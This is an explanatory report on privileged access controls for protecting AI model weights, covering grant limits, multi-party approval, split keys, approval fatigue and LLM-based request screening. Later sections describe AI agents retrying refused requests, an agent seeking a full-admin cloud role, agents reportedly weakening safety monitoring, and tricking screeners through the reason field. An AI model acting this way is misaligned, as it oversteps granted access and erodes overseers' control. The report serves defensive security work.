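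Microsoft's continuous access evaluation shortens the time that a service can go on accepting a token after the user's status has changed. Entra notifies the service of certain events, and the service can then reject a token that has not expired. Without this feature, access to Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software developers, could last up to an hour after an administrator disabled the account (Wong, 2025). Microsoft made continuous access evaluation generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

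According to Microsoft, five events trigger continuous evaluation: the deletion or disabling of an account, a password change, the switching on of multifactor authentication, explicit revocation by an administrator, and a raised risk rating for the user. Because the end of a role activation is not one of them, continuous evaluation helps against a dismissed employee or a detected thief, but not when an ordinary grant runs out. An organization could presumably revoke the engineer's tokens at the end of every grant, but she would then have to log in again. Deleting a temporary account would also trigger continuous evaluation, which is an advantage of that method.

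Tokens under this system can also last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). The blogger lydiagraslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that the long token is safer because a service can cut it off at any time, while applications without this feature check again only when a token is due for renewal. That is true for the five events, but a service that relied on the role recorded in a token could keep accepting an expired role for much longer than before. The broker described by He and Yu avoids this problem by checking for revocation before every operation.

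### How much exposure a time limit removes

Forty engineers with standing privilege account for 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 privileged account-hours a year. If each engineer instead needs two 2-hour grants a week, the total is 40 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 8,320 account-hours, or about 2.4 percent of the standing total. This is also the chance that a given engineer's account has privileges at a random moment. It is a reasonable measure of the risk from a thief who gets a single try, such as someone who buys a stolen password shortly before the company resets it.

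The revocation gap raises the figure. If every grant lasts two hours too long, as in the AWS example, the total doubles to 16,640 account-hours, or 4.7 percent. With 12-hour sessions, a two-hour grant can last up to 15 hours, which brings the total to 62,400 account-hours, or about 18 percent. These are worst cases, because they assume that someone opens a session at the end of every grant. Even so, the session limit is the first place to look, because cutting it from 12 hours to one removes up to 45,760 account-hours, while cutting grants from two hours to one removes 4,160.

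### An attacker who can wait

The calculation is much less reassuring when the attacker already controls an engineer's laptop and can wait for her to get a grant. Suppose that she receives grants at random times at an average rate of *r* per day, and that the attacker stays on the laptop for *t* days. The chance that at least one grant begins during that time is

1 − exp(−*rt*)

With two grants a week, *r* is 2/7 per day. The chance of at least one grant is 25 percent after one day, 58 percent after three days and 94 percent after ten days. The LastPass intruder had about six weeks between breaking into an engineer's home computer and finishing the copying, so at this rate a grant during that time would be almost certain.

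The formula does not include the grant's duration. An organization that shortens its grants from two hours to ten minutes cuts its account-hours by more than 90%, but an attacker is just as likely to encounter a grant. Shorter grants help only if they expire before the attacker can finish, and malware that waits for a grant can act within seconds.

The model assumes that grants are independent and equally likely on any day, but real repairs come in clusters. If the engineer is on call one week in five and gets all her grants in that week, an attacker's ten-day stay that starts at a random time overlaps with that week only 17 times in 35, so the chance falls from 94 percent to at most 49 percent. The model also assumes that nobody notices the attacker and that the attacker can use any grant the engineer gets. It favors the defender by assuming that the attacker waits for a grant instead of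 requesting one.

Three measures change the result, in different ways.

- A hardware key is a small device that the user has to plug in or touch when logging in. It stops a thief who has only her password. If the organization demands it at every activation, it also makes it harder for an attacker on the laptop to open a grant alone. It does nothing about a grant that the engineer has opened herself, because the attacker can use her session after she has touched the key.
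- A separate administrator workstation is a second computer that she uses only for privileged work, and never for email or browsing. If her grants work only there, an attacker on her everyday laptop meets none of them, and *r* is zero for that machine. But the restriction must cover use as well as activation. Microsoft warns that a user can activate a role on an approved device and then use it from an unapproved one, unless the organization adds a second policy to prevent this.
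- A narrower scope leaves the number of grants unchanged but makes most of them worthless to the attacker. If only one grant in ten allows access to model weights, the rate that matters drops to 0.2 a week, and the chance over ten days falls from 94 to 25 percent.

Separate workstations help the most in this model, though they are also the most inconvenient. Faster detection also helps by reducing *t*, but an organization would have to find the attacker within two and a half days to bring the chance down to about half.

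### Broad eligibility with automatic approval

Temporary grants are meant to be difficult for the wrong person to get, but an organization can remove that difficulty in the tool's settings. Google lets an administrator make a whole group eligible and choose "Activate access without approvals". AWS's sample policy for automatic approval lets members of one group connect to servers that belong to their own cost centre, and lets any employee whose number begins with "E-1" connect to servers marked for testing.

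Suppose all forty engineers are eligible for the same powerful role and the software approves every request. Its reports will show 8,320 account-hours of active access, but an attacker who takes over any of the forty accounts can get the role at any hour by typing a reason. Privileged access is therefore still obtainable for 350,400 account-hours. The attacker on the laptop doesn't have to wait for a grant either, unless activation requires something the attacker doesn't have, such as the hardware key. The engineers in effect still have standing privilege, although each request leaves a log entry and perhaps a notification, which help if someone reads them quickly.

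It makes sense to approve some requests automatically, since a server that breaks at night may need repair before a colleague wakes up. The marketing software company Emarsys requires engineers to get a colleague's or manager's approval during business hours, but its *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* states that they get full access without approval during on-call hours. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the approval step by waiting until then.

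An organization can keep automatic approval without opening the role to everyone by making fewer people eligible. If the forty engineers take turns on a five-week rota and only the eight on call are eligible, the obtainable total falls to 70,080 account-hours, a fifth of the original, and nobody has to wait for a colleague's approval. Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* record that since August 2026 customers have also been able to apply their own organization-wide constraints to Privileged Access Manager. AWS suggests automatic approval for servers that only display pages and store no lasting data, and human approval for databases. It also offers a policy that blocks automatic approval for chosen servers across an organization, which an AI developer could apply to every machine that holds model weights.

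## How second-person approval is designed and enforced

If the software approves every request, a thief with one engineer's account can obtain a grant alone. Under multi-party approval, the thief also needs a second account or a request convincing enough for a colleague to approve. Barrett and colleagues add that the rule deters employees, who risk discipline, and outsiders, who risk detection each time someone reads their request. *Multi-party Approval*, a guide from the cloud database company Snowflake, gives ransomware as the main reason for requiring a second approver. Without the rule, an attacker who hijacked one administrator account could deactivate a customer's encryption keys and leave all its data unreadable.

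Suppose ten engineers can all request and approve access, and a thief has a 5 percent chance of taking over each account in a given year. If one account is enough, the thief has a 40 percent chance of getting in. If the thief needs two accounts, the chance falls to 8.6 percent, and with three it is 1.2 percent. These figures assume each theft is independent of the others, which is optimistic, because a method that works on one company laptop often works on the next.

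### Who approves, and how many

Most tools stop people from approving their own requests. In Intune, the device management software that the Stryker intruder used, this applies even to Global Administrators, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*. But Snowflake counts the requester's vote by default if the requester is on the list of approvers, so its default minimum of two approvals can mean the requester and one other person. If an administrator lowers the minimum to one and still lets the requester's vote count, a requester on the list can apparently approve the request alone. Snowflake recommends a minimum of two for every rule.

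A teammate is likely to know whether a server is broken but may also be a friend of the requester, while a security officer has more distance but knows less about the repair. An organization can use both. Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* describes a preview feature with two levels of approval, in which a request reaches the second group only after enough people in the first have approved it. Someone who belongs to both groups can approve only once.

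Products differ on whether a program can approve requests. Microsoft forbids it in Entra, according to Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners*. Google allows service accounts and AI agents to approve requests if an administrator turns on a setting that is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings*. A program can check a fault report at night without waking anyone, but whoever controls the program also controls the approval.

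Requesters who can choose their approver will probably choose someone who tends to agree. AWS reduces this problem by emailing every member of a fixed approval team. Intune sends no notifications, and Microsoft advises people with urgent requests to contact an approver themselves. In practice, requesters who do this decide which approver looks at the request first.

Tools also differ in whether one approver can stop a request. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* gives the example of a team of five with a threshold of three, where the operation runs as soon as the third approval arrives, so a fourth member who spots a problem after that can't stop it. In Snowflake and Google Cloud, a single rejection ends the request, which is safer but lets an intruder with one approver's account block every repair. AWS treats no response within 24 hours as a rejection, which suits a request to export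 model weights much better than a request to fix a server.

### What the approval covers

An approver may consent to a role, a session or one exact command. A sample request in Google Cloud's documentation gives the reason "Renaming a file to mitigate issue #312", but the approver is deciding whether to give the requester the storage administrator role over a whole project for an hour. The approver refuses because somebody has already resolved the issue. In another sample, the approver allows a 45-minute version because existing policy permits it. Neither of the approver's reasons addresses whether renaming a file requires such broad access.

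Approving a session can limit the engineer to one connection to one server, but she can still type any command her account allows. Barrett and colleagues suggest that emergency work through a restricted machine could require a peer to approve each exact command. This would slow a repair that takes thirty commands, especially as the engineer often can't choose the next command until she has seen the result of the last. Barrett and colleagues recommend narrow approvals where possible and reserve broad ones for unusual actions that nobody has built a workflow for.

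### Tying approval to exact content

Suppose the engineer submits a script named restart.sh, which restarts the failed program. Her colleague reads its four lines and approves it. Before the script runs, the engineer, or a thief using her laptop, adds a fifth line that copies the model weights to an outside server. If the approval is tied only to the script's name, the server will run all five lines, and the log will show that a colleague approved the script.

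To block scripts changed after approval, the approval software can store a hash of the approved script, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. Just before running the script, the server recalculates the hash and refuses to continue if the two differ. It must then run the same copy it checked, or someone could swap the file in between. The approval should also specify the server and any command options, and work only once. If the script downloads a second file and runs it, that file needs a hash too, because an attacker could change it without touching the script.

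Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had this flaw until July 2025. Users approved a settings file that told the editor which outside programs to start. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, an attacker who could edit the file in a shared code repository could replace a harmless command after a user had accepted it. The editor gave no new warning. Check Point Research, which reported the problem to Cursor, found that after the fix even an added space triggered a new approval request.

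Snowflake ties approval to the text of a database command. The requester must rerun exactly the same statement within three days, and the software matches it to the approved request. The same statement may still have a different effect when it is rerun. Snowflake's own example activates an encryption key without naming it, so the result presumably depends on which key the customer has registered by then. The broker designed by He and Yu addresses this by also checking that the target system has not changed since the authorization.

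AWS carries out the operation automatically once enough people have approved it, so the requester has no time to alter it. With Intune, according to Microsoft, a program that submits a script sends the whole request, including the script, a second time with an approval code attached. This is safe only if Intune compares the two copies, and Microsoft's instructions do not mention such a check.

An approval that exactly matches the content still fails as a safeguard if the approver's screen shows false details. In February 2025 thieves took US$1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit with a transaction that carried valid signatures from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid (2025). The security company NCC Group found that malicious code in the signing website replaced the transaction just before each person signed it and restored the original details afterwards. The signers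 saw a routine transfer and did not check the full details on their separate signing devices, according to an account in Communications of the ACM. A hash would not have helped, because the signatures correctly matched the malicious transaction.

### Google's second person and second device

Barrett and colleagues point out a related weakness in multi-party approval. At large companies, all the parties usually use the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several or all of them. Google addresses this with an extra check it calls three-factor authorization, although it involves no third person.

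The engineer sends a sensitive command from her managed desktop computer. The production system runs it only with a cryptographically signed approval from a separate authorization service. That service shows the command on the engineer's phone, which has stricter security settings than her computer, and signs the approval after she confirms. Because the details don't pass through the desktop, malware there cannot simply show her a harmless command in place of the real one.

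A separate administrator workstation would give similar protection and did best in the earlier model of a patient attacker, but Google's experience with it was discouraging. People wanted much the same features on both machines, and the second set of computers was expensive to maintain and easy to neglect once managers stopped worrying about the problem. Employees more readily accepted restrictions on a phone, such as a short list of permitted apps.

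Barrett and colleagues recommend choosing between the checks according to the threat. Multi-party approval guards against a lone insider or one compromised computer. The phone check is for very risky operations where an attacker may control many computers, but by itself it does not stop a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request. To cover most of these threats together, they suggest a phone check for the requester and ordinary approval through a web page for the second person. A dishonest employee who can also take over a colleague's computer could still defeat this combination.

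They also warn that the system has little value unless approvers can say no. An engineer may hesitate to refuse a manager, or anyone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals, though neither stops a bad request at the time.

### Software rules and split keys

In most approval systems, a program collects the votes and sends the target system a message that the request has passed. Anyone who administers that program, or the login system behind it, may be able to produce the same message without the approvers. For example, until February 2026, an administrator of AWS's login service could have reset an approver's credentials and voted in the approver's name. AWS now emails a six-digit code to the approver's registered address and counts the vote only if the approver enters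 the code within ten minutes (AWS, 2026). This protection depends partly on the security of the email system, which another administrator may control.

Vendors also require approval for changes to the approval process itself. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, an active team must approve any change to its own membership or threshold. Snowflake requires approval for changes to its approval rules and to the settings that connect it to a company's login system. It also blocks attempts to delete an approver and requires approval before anyone resets an approver's password with a database command. These measures restrain the customer's administrators, but the customer still has to trust the vendor, whose support staff can intervene in an emergency.

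Cryptographic enforcement relies less on such trust, because the operation needs a key that no single person holds. In secret sharing, a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, software splits a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer reveal nothing. For a 2-of-3 example, take the secret 7 and a random number, 3. Calculate

7 + 3*x*

for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three holders receive 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them know two points on a line and can work backwards to its value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. From 10 to 2 is a step of −8, which equals 3 in remainders of 11, and 10 − 3 = 7. One holder alone knows a single point, and exactly one line runs through that point from each possible secret between 0 and 10, so the share rules nothing out. Real systems use a very large prime number instead of 11.

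In the simplest version, the holders must combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine gets the whole key. Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview* describes a service that avoids this by giving each administrator a separate key. (An HSM, or hardware security module, is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them.) One administrator proposes an operation, the required number of administrators sign it with keys they created outside Google, and someone must then execute it within 24 hours of the proposal. Being able to edit a database of approvals would not let an administrator forge these signatures.

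The signatures are needed only to manage the device. Someone with ordinary permissions can use a key stored on it without anyone else's consent. An AI developer that encrypted its weights with such a key would still need a separate rule about who may decrypt them.

Requiring several keys can also lock out people entitled to act. The table is based on three assumptions: each holder has a 90 percent chance of responding within an hour, a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each key, and all these events are independent.

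| Keys required | Chance that enough holders respond | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 81% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |

A 2-of-3 rule does better than a single key on both counts because it has a spare holder. It still fails about one time in 36, and the engineer with a broken server has to wait for two people to wake up. It is also doubtful that the three holders are independent if they all work in the same office or depend on the same phone network.

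A lost key is worse than a slow response. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election because counting the votes required keys from all three trustees and one had lost theirs (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, 2025). It chose a 2-of-3 rule for the repeat election. The new rule protects against another lost key, but two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

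Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance* requires at least three key holders and two approvals. The number of approvals must be lower than the number of holders, so losing one key does not block approval. If a customer loses too many keys, Google cannot help, and the device eventually shuts down because its regular refresh needs the same approvals. Google recommends keeping a spare key somewhere safe, but the spare must not give one person enough keys to act alone.

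### Ways around the approver

An administrator often has one account for email and another for privileged work, and an approval rule that only compares account names will treat them as two people. CISA's advice after the Stryker attack to require a second account has this weakness. One Identity's identity software lets customers bar people from deciding their own requests, and it then removes all of the requester's linked identities from the approvers. This works only if the organization has recorded which accounts belong to the same person, and an account an intruder has just created won't be in that record.

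An attacker can also target the approvers. SpecterOps, a company that maps attack paths through Microsoft's directory, warns that someone who compromises an approver for an Entra role could approve the role's activation and gain its privileges. Adding a new approver may be even easier. Intune takes its approvers from a security group, so anyone who can edit the group's membership can choose the approvers, even if they have no other power over Intune. The group therefore needs to be protected at least as strongly as the operations its members approve.

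There may also be a way to make the same change without approval. Intune's approval rule used to cover only administrators working interactively, so programs could make the same changes without a second person. Microsoft has since extended the rule to programs, but a customer can exempt an application if another administrator agrees, and whoever controls that application can then skip approval. Requests that only read information never need approval. That is reasonable for a tool whose main danger is erasing devices, but in a system that stores model weights, the same rule would let someone copy them without approval.

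Employees who write software can also carry out a forbidden action by putting it into a program. According to Google Cloud (2025), Google checks before deployment that production software has passed review, particularly if the software can access sensitive data. This makes it harder for one employee, or someone using one stolen account, to reach customer data through code.

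## Why approvers stop checking requests

A second person adds protection only if they read the request, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and people stop paying close attention after enough of these prompts. Since August 2026, an automated check has done this job by default on several plans. The Uber intruder exploited a crude form of approval fatigue by wearing down a contractor with repeated login prompts.

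Approvers stop checking requests for several reasons besides volume. Malicious requests are so rare that most approvers have never seen one. The approver may not know enough to judge the request, like the escorts at Microsoft who supervised engineers' work without understanding it. It is awkward to refuse a colleague, especially a senior one. The approver may also believe that someone else has already checked. Cutting the number of requests reduces the workload but does little to help an approver who doesn't understand them.

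### One malicious request in 10,000

Suppose a company's ten approvers share 10,000 requests a year, one of which is malicious. Each approver handles about four requests per working day and sees a malicious one about once every ten years. The table compares two ways of handling the requests, assuming that careful approvers catch 90 percent of malicious requests and wrongly refuse 1 percent of legitimate ones.

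| Result over a year | Careful approvers | Approvers who accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused, on average | 0.9 | 0 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 100 | 0 |
| Share of requests approved | 99.0% | 100% |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 99.0% | 99.99% |

Approvers who accept everything make far fewer mistakes than careful ones. Only about one in 112 of the careful approvers' refusals is right, and each of the others delays somebody's work. Few people would keep refusing requests with that record. For half of their refusals to be right, careful approvers could wrongly refuse only about one legitimate request in 11,000. Asking the requester a question disrupts work much less than refusing, so approvers need an easy way to ask.

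The example also shows why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The approval rates of careful and careless approvers differ by one percentage point in the example, so a company that sees only its own rate can't tell which kind it has. The rate may also be high because the approval rule works and people who expect a refusal don't ask. To find out whether approvers are reading requests, the company has to know how many bad ones they received.

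### Measured approval rates

Amazon has published 32,769 past decisions in which people manually allowed or denied employees access to resources. It released the data for a contest to predict such decisions automatically. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) reports that about 93 percent of the decisions were approvals, but this figure does not show how many of those approvals were justified.

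Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. They are evidently willing to reject something they can judge, although plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

Anthropic then tested attention directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue from repeated prompts can explain only that drop, because most testers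 approved the command even when they had seen few prompts.

The testers were not risking their own code, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also sells the automated check it compared them with. A colleague who sees four access requests a day should do better than these testers, but would have to do much better to match the 90 percent assumed in the table.

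### Warnings, access reviews and hospital checks

Research on security warnings suggests that approvers stop checking requests out of habit. According to a summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), few phone users pay attention to or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. The design of a warning strongly affects whether it works. These studies probably overstate the problem for trained approvers, because they concern people protecting their own devices, who have no duty to check. But familiarity should still affect approvers, who are likely to treat a request for model weights like one for a test server if the two look the same.

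People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that professionals are affected too, including radiologists and US airport screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1 percent. The malicious request in the example is rarer still, at 0.01 percent. The size of the effect may be different for approvers, though, because they read requests rather than search images.

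Access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm that staff still need the rights they hold, are a closer comparison. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, cite a case in which reviewers revoked 1.2 percent of the rights they examined. Ten experts they interviewed estimated that about 23 percent of rights in mid-sized and large organizations are excessive. The two figures come from different sources, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it. Baumer and colleagues point to unequal consequences. A manager who wrongly revokes a right soon gets a complaint and takes the blame, while a wrongly confirmed right goes unnoticed and everyone who confirmed it before shares the responsibility.

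They also ran an experiment that removed the social pressure and supplied the missing context. They gave 102 university students 160 access rights to review, half of them excessive, and a one-page description that contained everything needed to decide. About a fifth of the rights the students kept were excessive. Longer reviews were not generally better, but the six students who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than the rest. An organization could therefore flag approvals that arrive too quickly for anyone to have read the request.

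Hospitals have the longest record of requiring a second person to check. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse worked independently for only 36 of these, or 1 percent. For 92.5 percent the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the dose they had worked out. Required checks had no significant association with fewer errors, but only 231 of these doses had a missing or incomplete check, too few to rule out a modest benefit. When checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for doses that nurses chose to double-check, perhaps because they checked when they had a reason to.

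A message that reads "server 12 is down, I need to restart it, can you approve?" primes the approver by supplying both the diagnosis and the remedy, so the approver only has to agree. An approver checking independently would read the fault report and decide what access the repair needs before looking at what the engineer asked for.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the nursing literature, describes most of the causes that also lead to poor approval of access requests. Nurses are short of time and see little risk, each relies on the other to be careful, and junior nurses hesitate to question a senior's work. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's wards, a nurse explains skipping the full check on a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right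 today". The dose usually is still right, and so is an engineer's weekly request for the same server. A dose is easier to check than an access request, because it is either right or wrong and nobody is trying to deceive the nurse. Nurses still have difficulty keeping their checks independent, which suggests that approvers will too.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

One remedy is to require fewer approvals. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied a unit that stopped requiring double checks for most medicines and found no difference in error rates or harm to patients. At the nurses' average of 6.4 minutes per check, 10,000 approvals a year would take 1,067 hours, which an organization could use for the requests that matter. Narrower requests are easier to judge, but they increase the number of approvals,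 since a repair that one broad grant would cover may need thirty narrow ones. Safe proxies reduce this problem by packaging a common repair as a single operation with a known effect.

Approving low-risk requests automatically would also reduce the load. If software handled 9,000 of the 10,000 requests, each approver would see about two a week. An attacker would then try to fit a request into the automatic category, so the category has to stay narrow, but people tend to widen it. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and according to Anthropic, many of these rules in practice allowed almost any command. Claude Code's built-in list of safe actions includes reading files, and Intune exempts read-only requests, but both rules would be wrong for model weights.

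Planted test requests make bad requests less rare. If the company added 100 fake malicious requests a year, about 1 percent of the requests approvers saw would be bad. The evidence that this improves detection is weak. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening. Test requests are more useful for measuring how often approvers catch bad requests, which the company can't learn from the approval rate. Approvers may learn to recognize the tests, though, and approving a test must not grant any real access.

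Random assignment stops requesters from choosing an approver who accepts everything. If one of ten approvers does this, a requester who can choose will always find that person, while a randomly assigned request reaches them one time in ten. This argument rests on arithmetic, not a trial, and a requester can get around the rule by asking again. After ten fresh requests, the chance of having reached the careless approver is 65 percent, so the software should send a repeated request back to whoever refused it. A randomly chosen approver is also less likely to understand the work. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), an interview study of access reviews, found that reviewers need to know about the users, their jobs, their rights and the history of their access. A teammate would already know much of this, but the software would have to show it to a randomly chosen approver.

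A program can check facts that people skip, such as whether a ticket exists, is still open, names the same server and belongs to the requester. This would catch the invented ticket numbers that Microsoft's tool accepts. *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for fixed rules. In its test, a language model decided 10 of 14 requests for company data correctly, and 13 after the researchers added rules that the model could not override. With the rules in place, it approved none of the requests that policy required it to deny. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate an error rate. A ticket check fails if an attacker can open a ticket, so for sensitive systems the ticket should come from a monitoring system or another person. An approver who sees that the ticket has passed may also assume that the request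 is valid.

### Language models as screeners

A language model can read every request without getting tired. In Anthropic's study, the model that screens Claude Code's actions blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and this rate did not fall in longer sessions. In earlier tests, Anthropic's screener mistakenly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about 40 of the 10,000 access requests in the example, compared with 100 for the careful approvers. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

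Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested models on permission requests from phone apps, using 14,682 decisions by 307 users. The models agreed with the majority of users in up to 86 percent of cases. When a model that was adapted to one user's stated preferences disagreed with that user's earlier decision, the user on reflection preferred the model's choice 49 percent of the time. These results are encouraging for honest requests, but Groschupp and colleagues assumed that no app would try to trick the model, and an approval system exists partly to stop people who try to trick it.

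The reason field is the obvious place to try to trick a model that screens access requests, because the requester writes it and the model reads it. Anthropic removes an agent's own explanations before its screener sees an action, so that the agent can't use them to persuade the screener. An access screener could likewise ignore the stated reason and check only the role, the server and the verified ticket, but it would then lose the information that justifies an unusual request. Wording that tricks the model once is also likely to work on other copies of it, whereas human approvers differ in what they notice.

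Having a person check requests after the model may add less protection than it seems to. In Anthropic's study, the model missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Together they would have stopped 89.6 percent of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the model alone. People who saw only the few requests a model was unsure about might pay more attention than the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

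### AI agents that file requests

An AI agent that files one request a minute files 1,440 a day, but a person who spends two minutes on each can handle only 240 in an eight-hour day. Users of coding agents already face this problem and often respond by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

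Agents also respond to refusal differently from engineers, who will usually ask why a request failed. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, an interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. If a screener catches 89 percent of bad requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 30 percent when an agent submits three different versions and 90 percent when it submits twenty. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which exaggerates the risk because a screener will often judge similar requests alike. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An access system needs a similar limit that counts attempts by all the agents working on one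 task.

An agent can ask for too much without malicious intent. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The screener caught the mismatch. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

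Checking requests one at a time also misses harmful combinations. One agent might ask to copy model weights to a backup server, and another might ask to open that server to an outside network. Each request could have a good reason, but together they would expose the weights. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* makes the general point that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action.

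Approving a plan instead of each step gives a person fewer decisions and more context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as one way to reduce fatigue, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. Software must then hold the agent to the approved plan. He and Yu's broker could do this, but it relies on an earlier stage to judge whether an operation is safe. At that stage, a group of automated validators assesses each proposal, and He and Yu accept that individual validators may be compromised or biased. In commercial coding agents, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to answering the prompts is often an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control.

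## Privileged access management platforms and attacks on them

After somebody approves the engineer's request, many organizations use a PAM platform to log her in to the server. A full platform has a vault that stores encrypted passwords and keys, a rotation service that changes them, an approval workflow, a session broker that connects people to servers, a recorder, and a secrets service that supplies passwords to programs. Vendors also sell these parts separately, so a flaw in one product may not affect a company's vault, even if the same vendor made both.

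### One session through the platform

Suppose the AI developer with the broken server uses a PAM platform. At two in the morning, the engineer logs in to the platform with her own account and a second factor. She picks the server from a list, enters the fault report number and waits for her colleague's approval.

The broker then takes the password for the server's administrator account from the vault, connects to the server and logs in. It passes her keystrokes to the server and the server's output to her screen. The password never reaches her laptop, so malware there cannot copy it. Vendors call this credential injection. NSS, a reseller, advertises it as a feature of BeyondTrust's Privileged Remote Access, along with a vault and automatic rotation.

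The recorder saves the commands she types, or a video of her screen if she uses a graphical program. When her two hours are up, the broker can cut the connection, so her session doesn't outlast the grant as it could in some cloud tools. The rotation service then sets a new random password on the server.

Some equipment, such as an old network switch, doesn't work with a broker. The platform then has to show the user the password, and only rotation can end their access. A copy made at a random time works for 15 days on average if the platform changes passwords every 30 days, but for two hours at most if it changes them after every two-hour session. Rotation can also lock everyone out of a server if the server accepts a new password but the vault fails to save it. A careful design saves the new password before setting it on the server and tests it afterwards.

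Credential injection hides the password but does not limit what the engineer can do once she is logged in. She could create a second administrator account and later log in to it directly, without a broker or a recording. To prevent this, the server must refuse administrator logins from anywhere except the broker. She could also make the server send the model weights to an outside address. Blocking file transfers at the broker would not stop this, because the traffic would not pass through it. The recording would show the command, but someone would have to watch it to notice. The forty engineers in the earlier example use 8,320 hours of grants a year, and watching all the recordings would take four people working full time.

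### Passwords for programs

HashiCorp Vault and CyberArk Conjur are two widely used secrets services. A program requests its database password from the service at startup, so nobody has to write the password into the program's code. The program must first prove its identity, and if it used another stored password to do so, that password would be exposed in the same way. Cloud providers offer a better method by issuing a signed statement that identifies the machine or program making the request.

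The program receives the actual password and can leak it, unlike the engineer who connects through the broker. A secrets service can reduce this risk by creating a new database account for each request and deleting it an hour later. Avirneni's broker for software builds works on the same principle.

### Hiding a permanent account or removing its power

A company that puts every administrator password in a PAM platform's vault can still have as much standing privilege as before, because the platform controls only who can use the passwords. With just-in-time elevation, accounts have no elevated privileges between grants.

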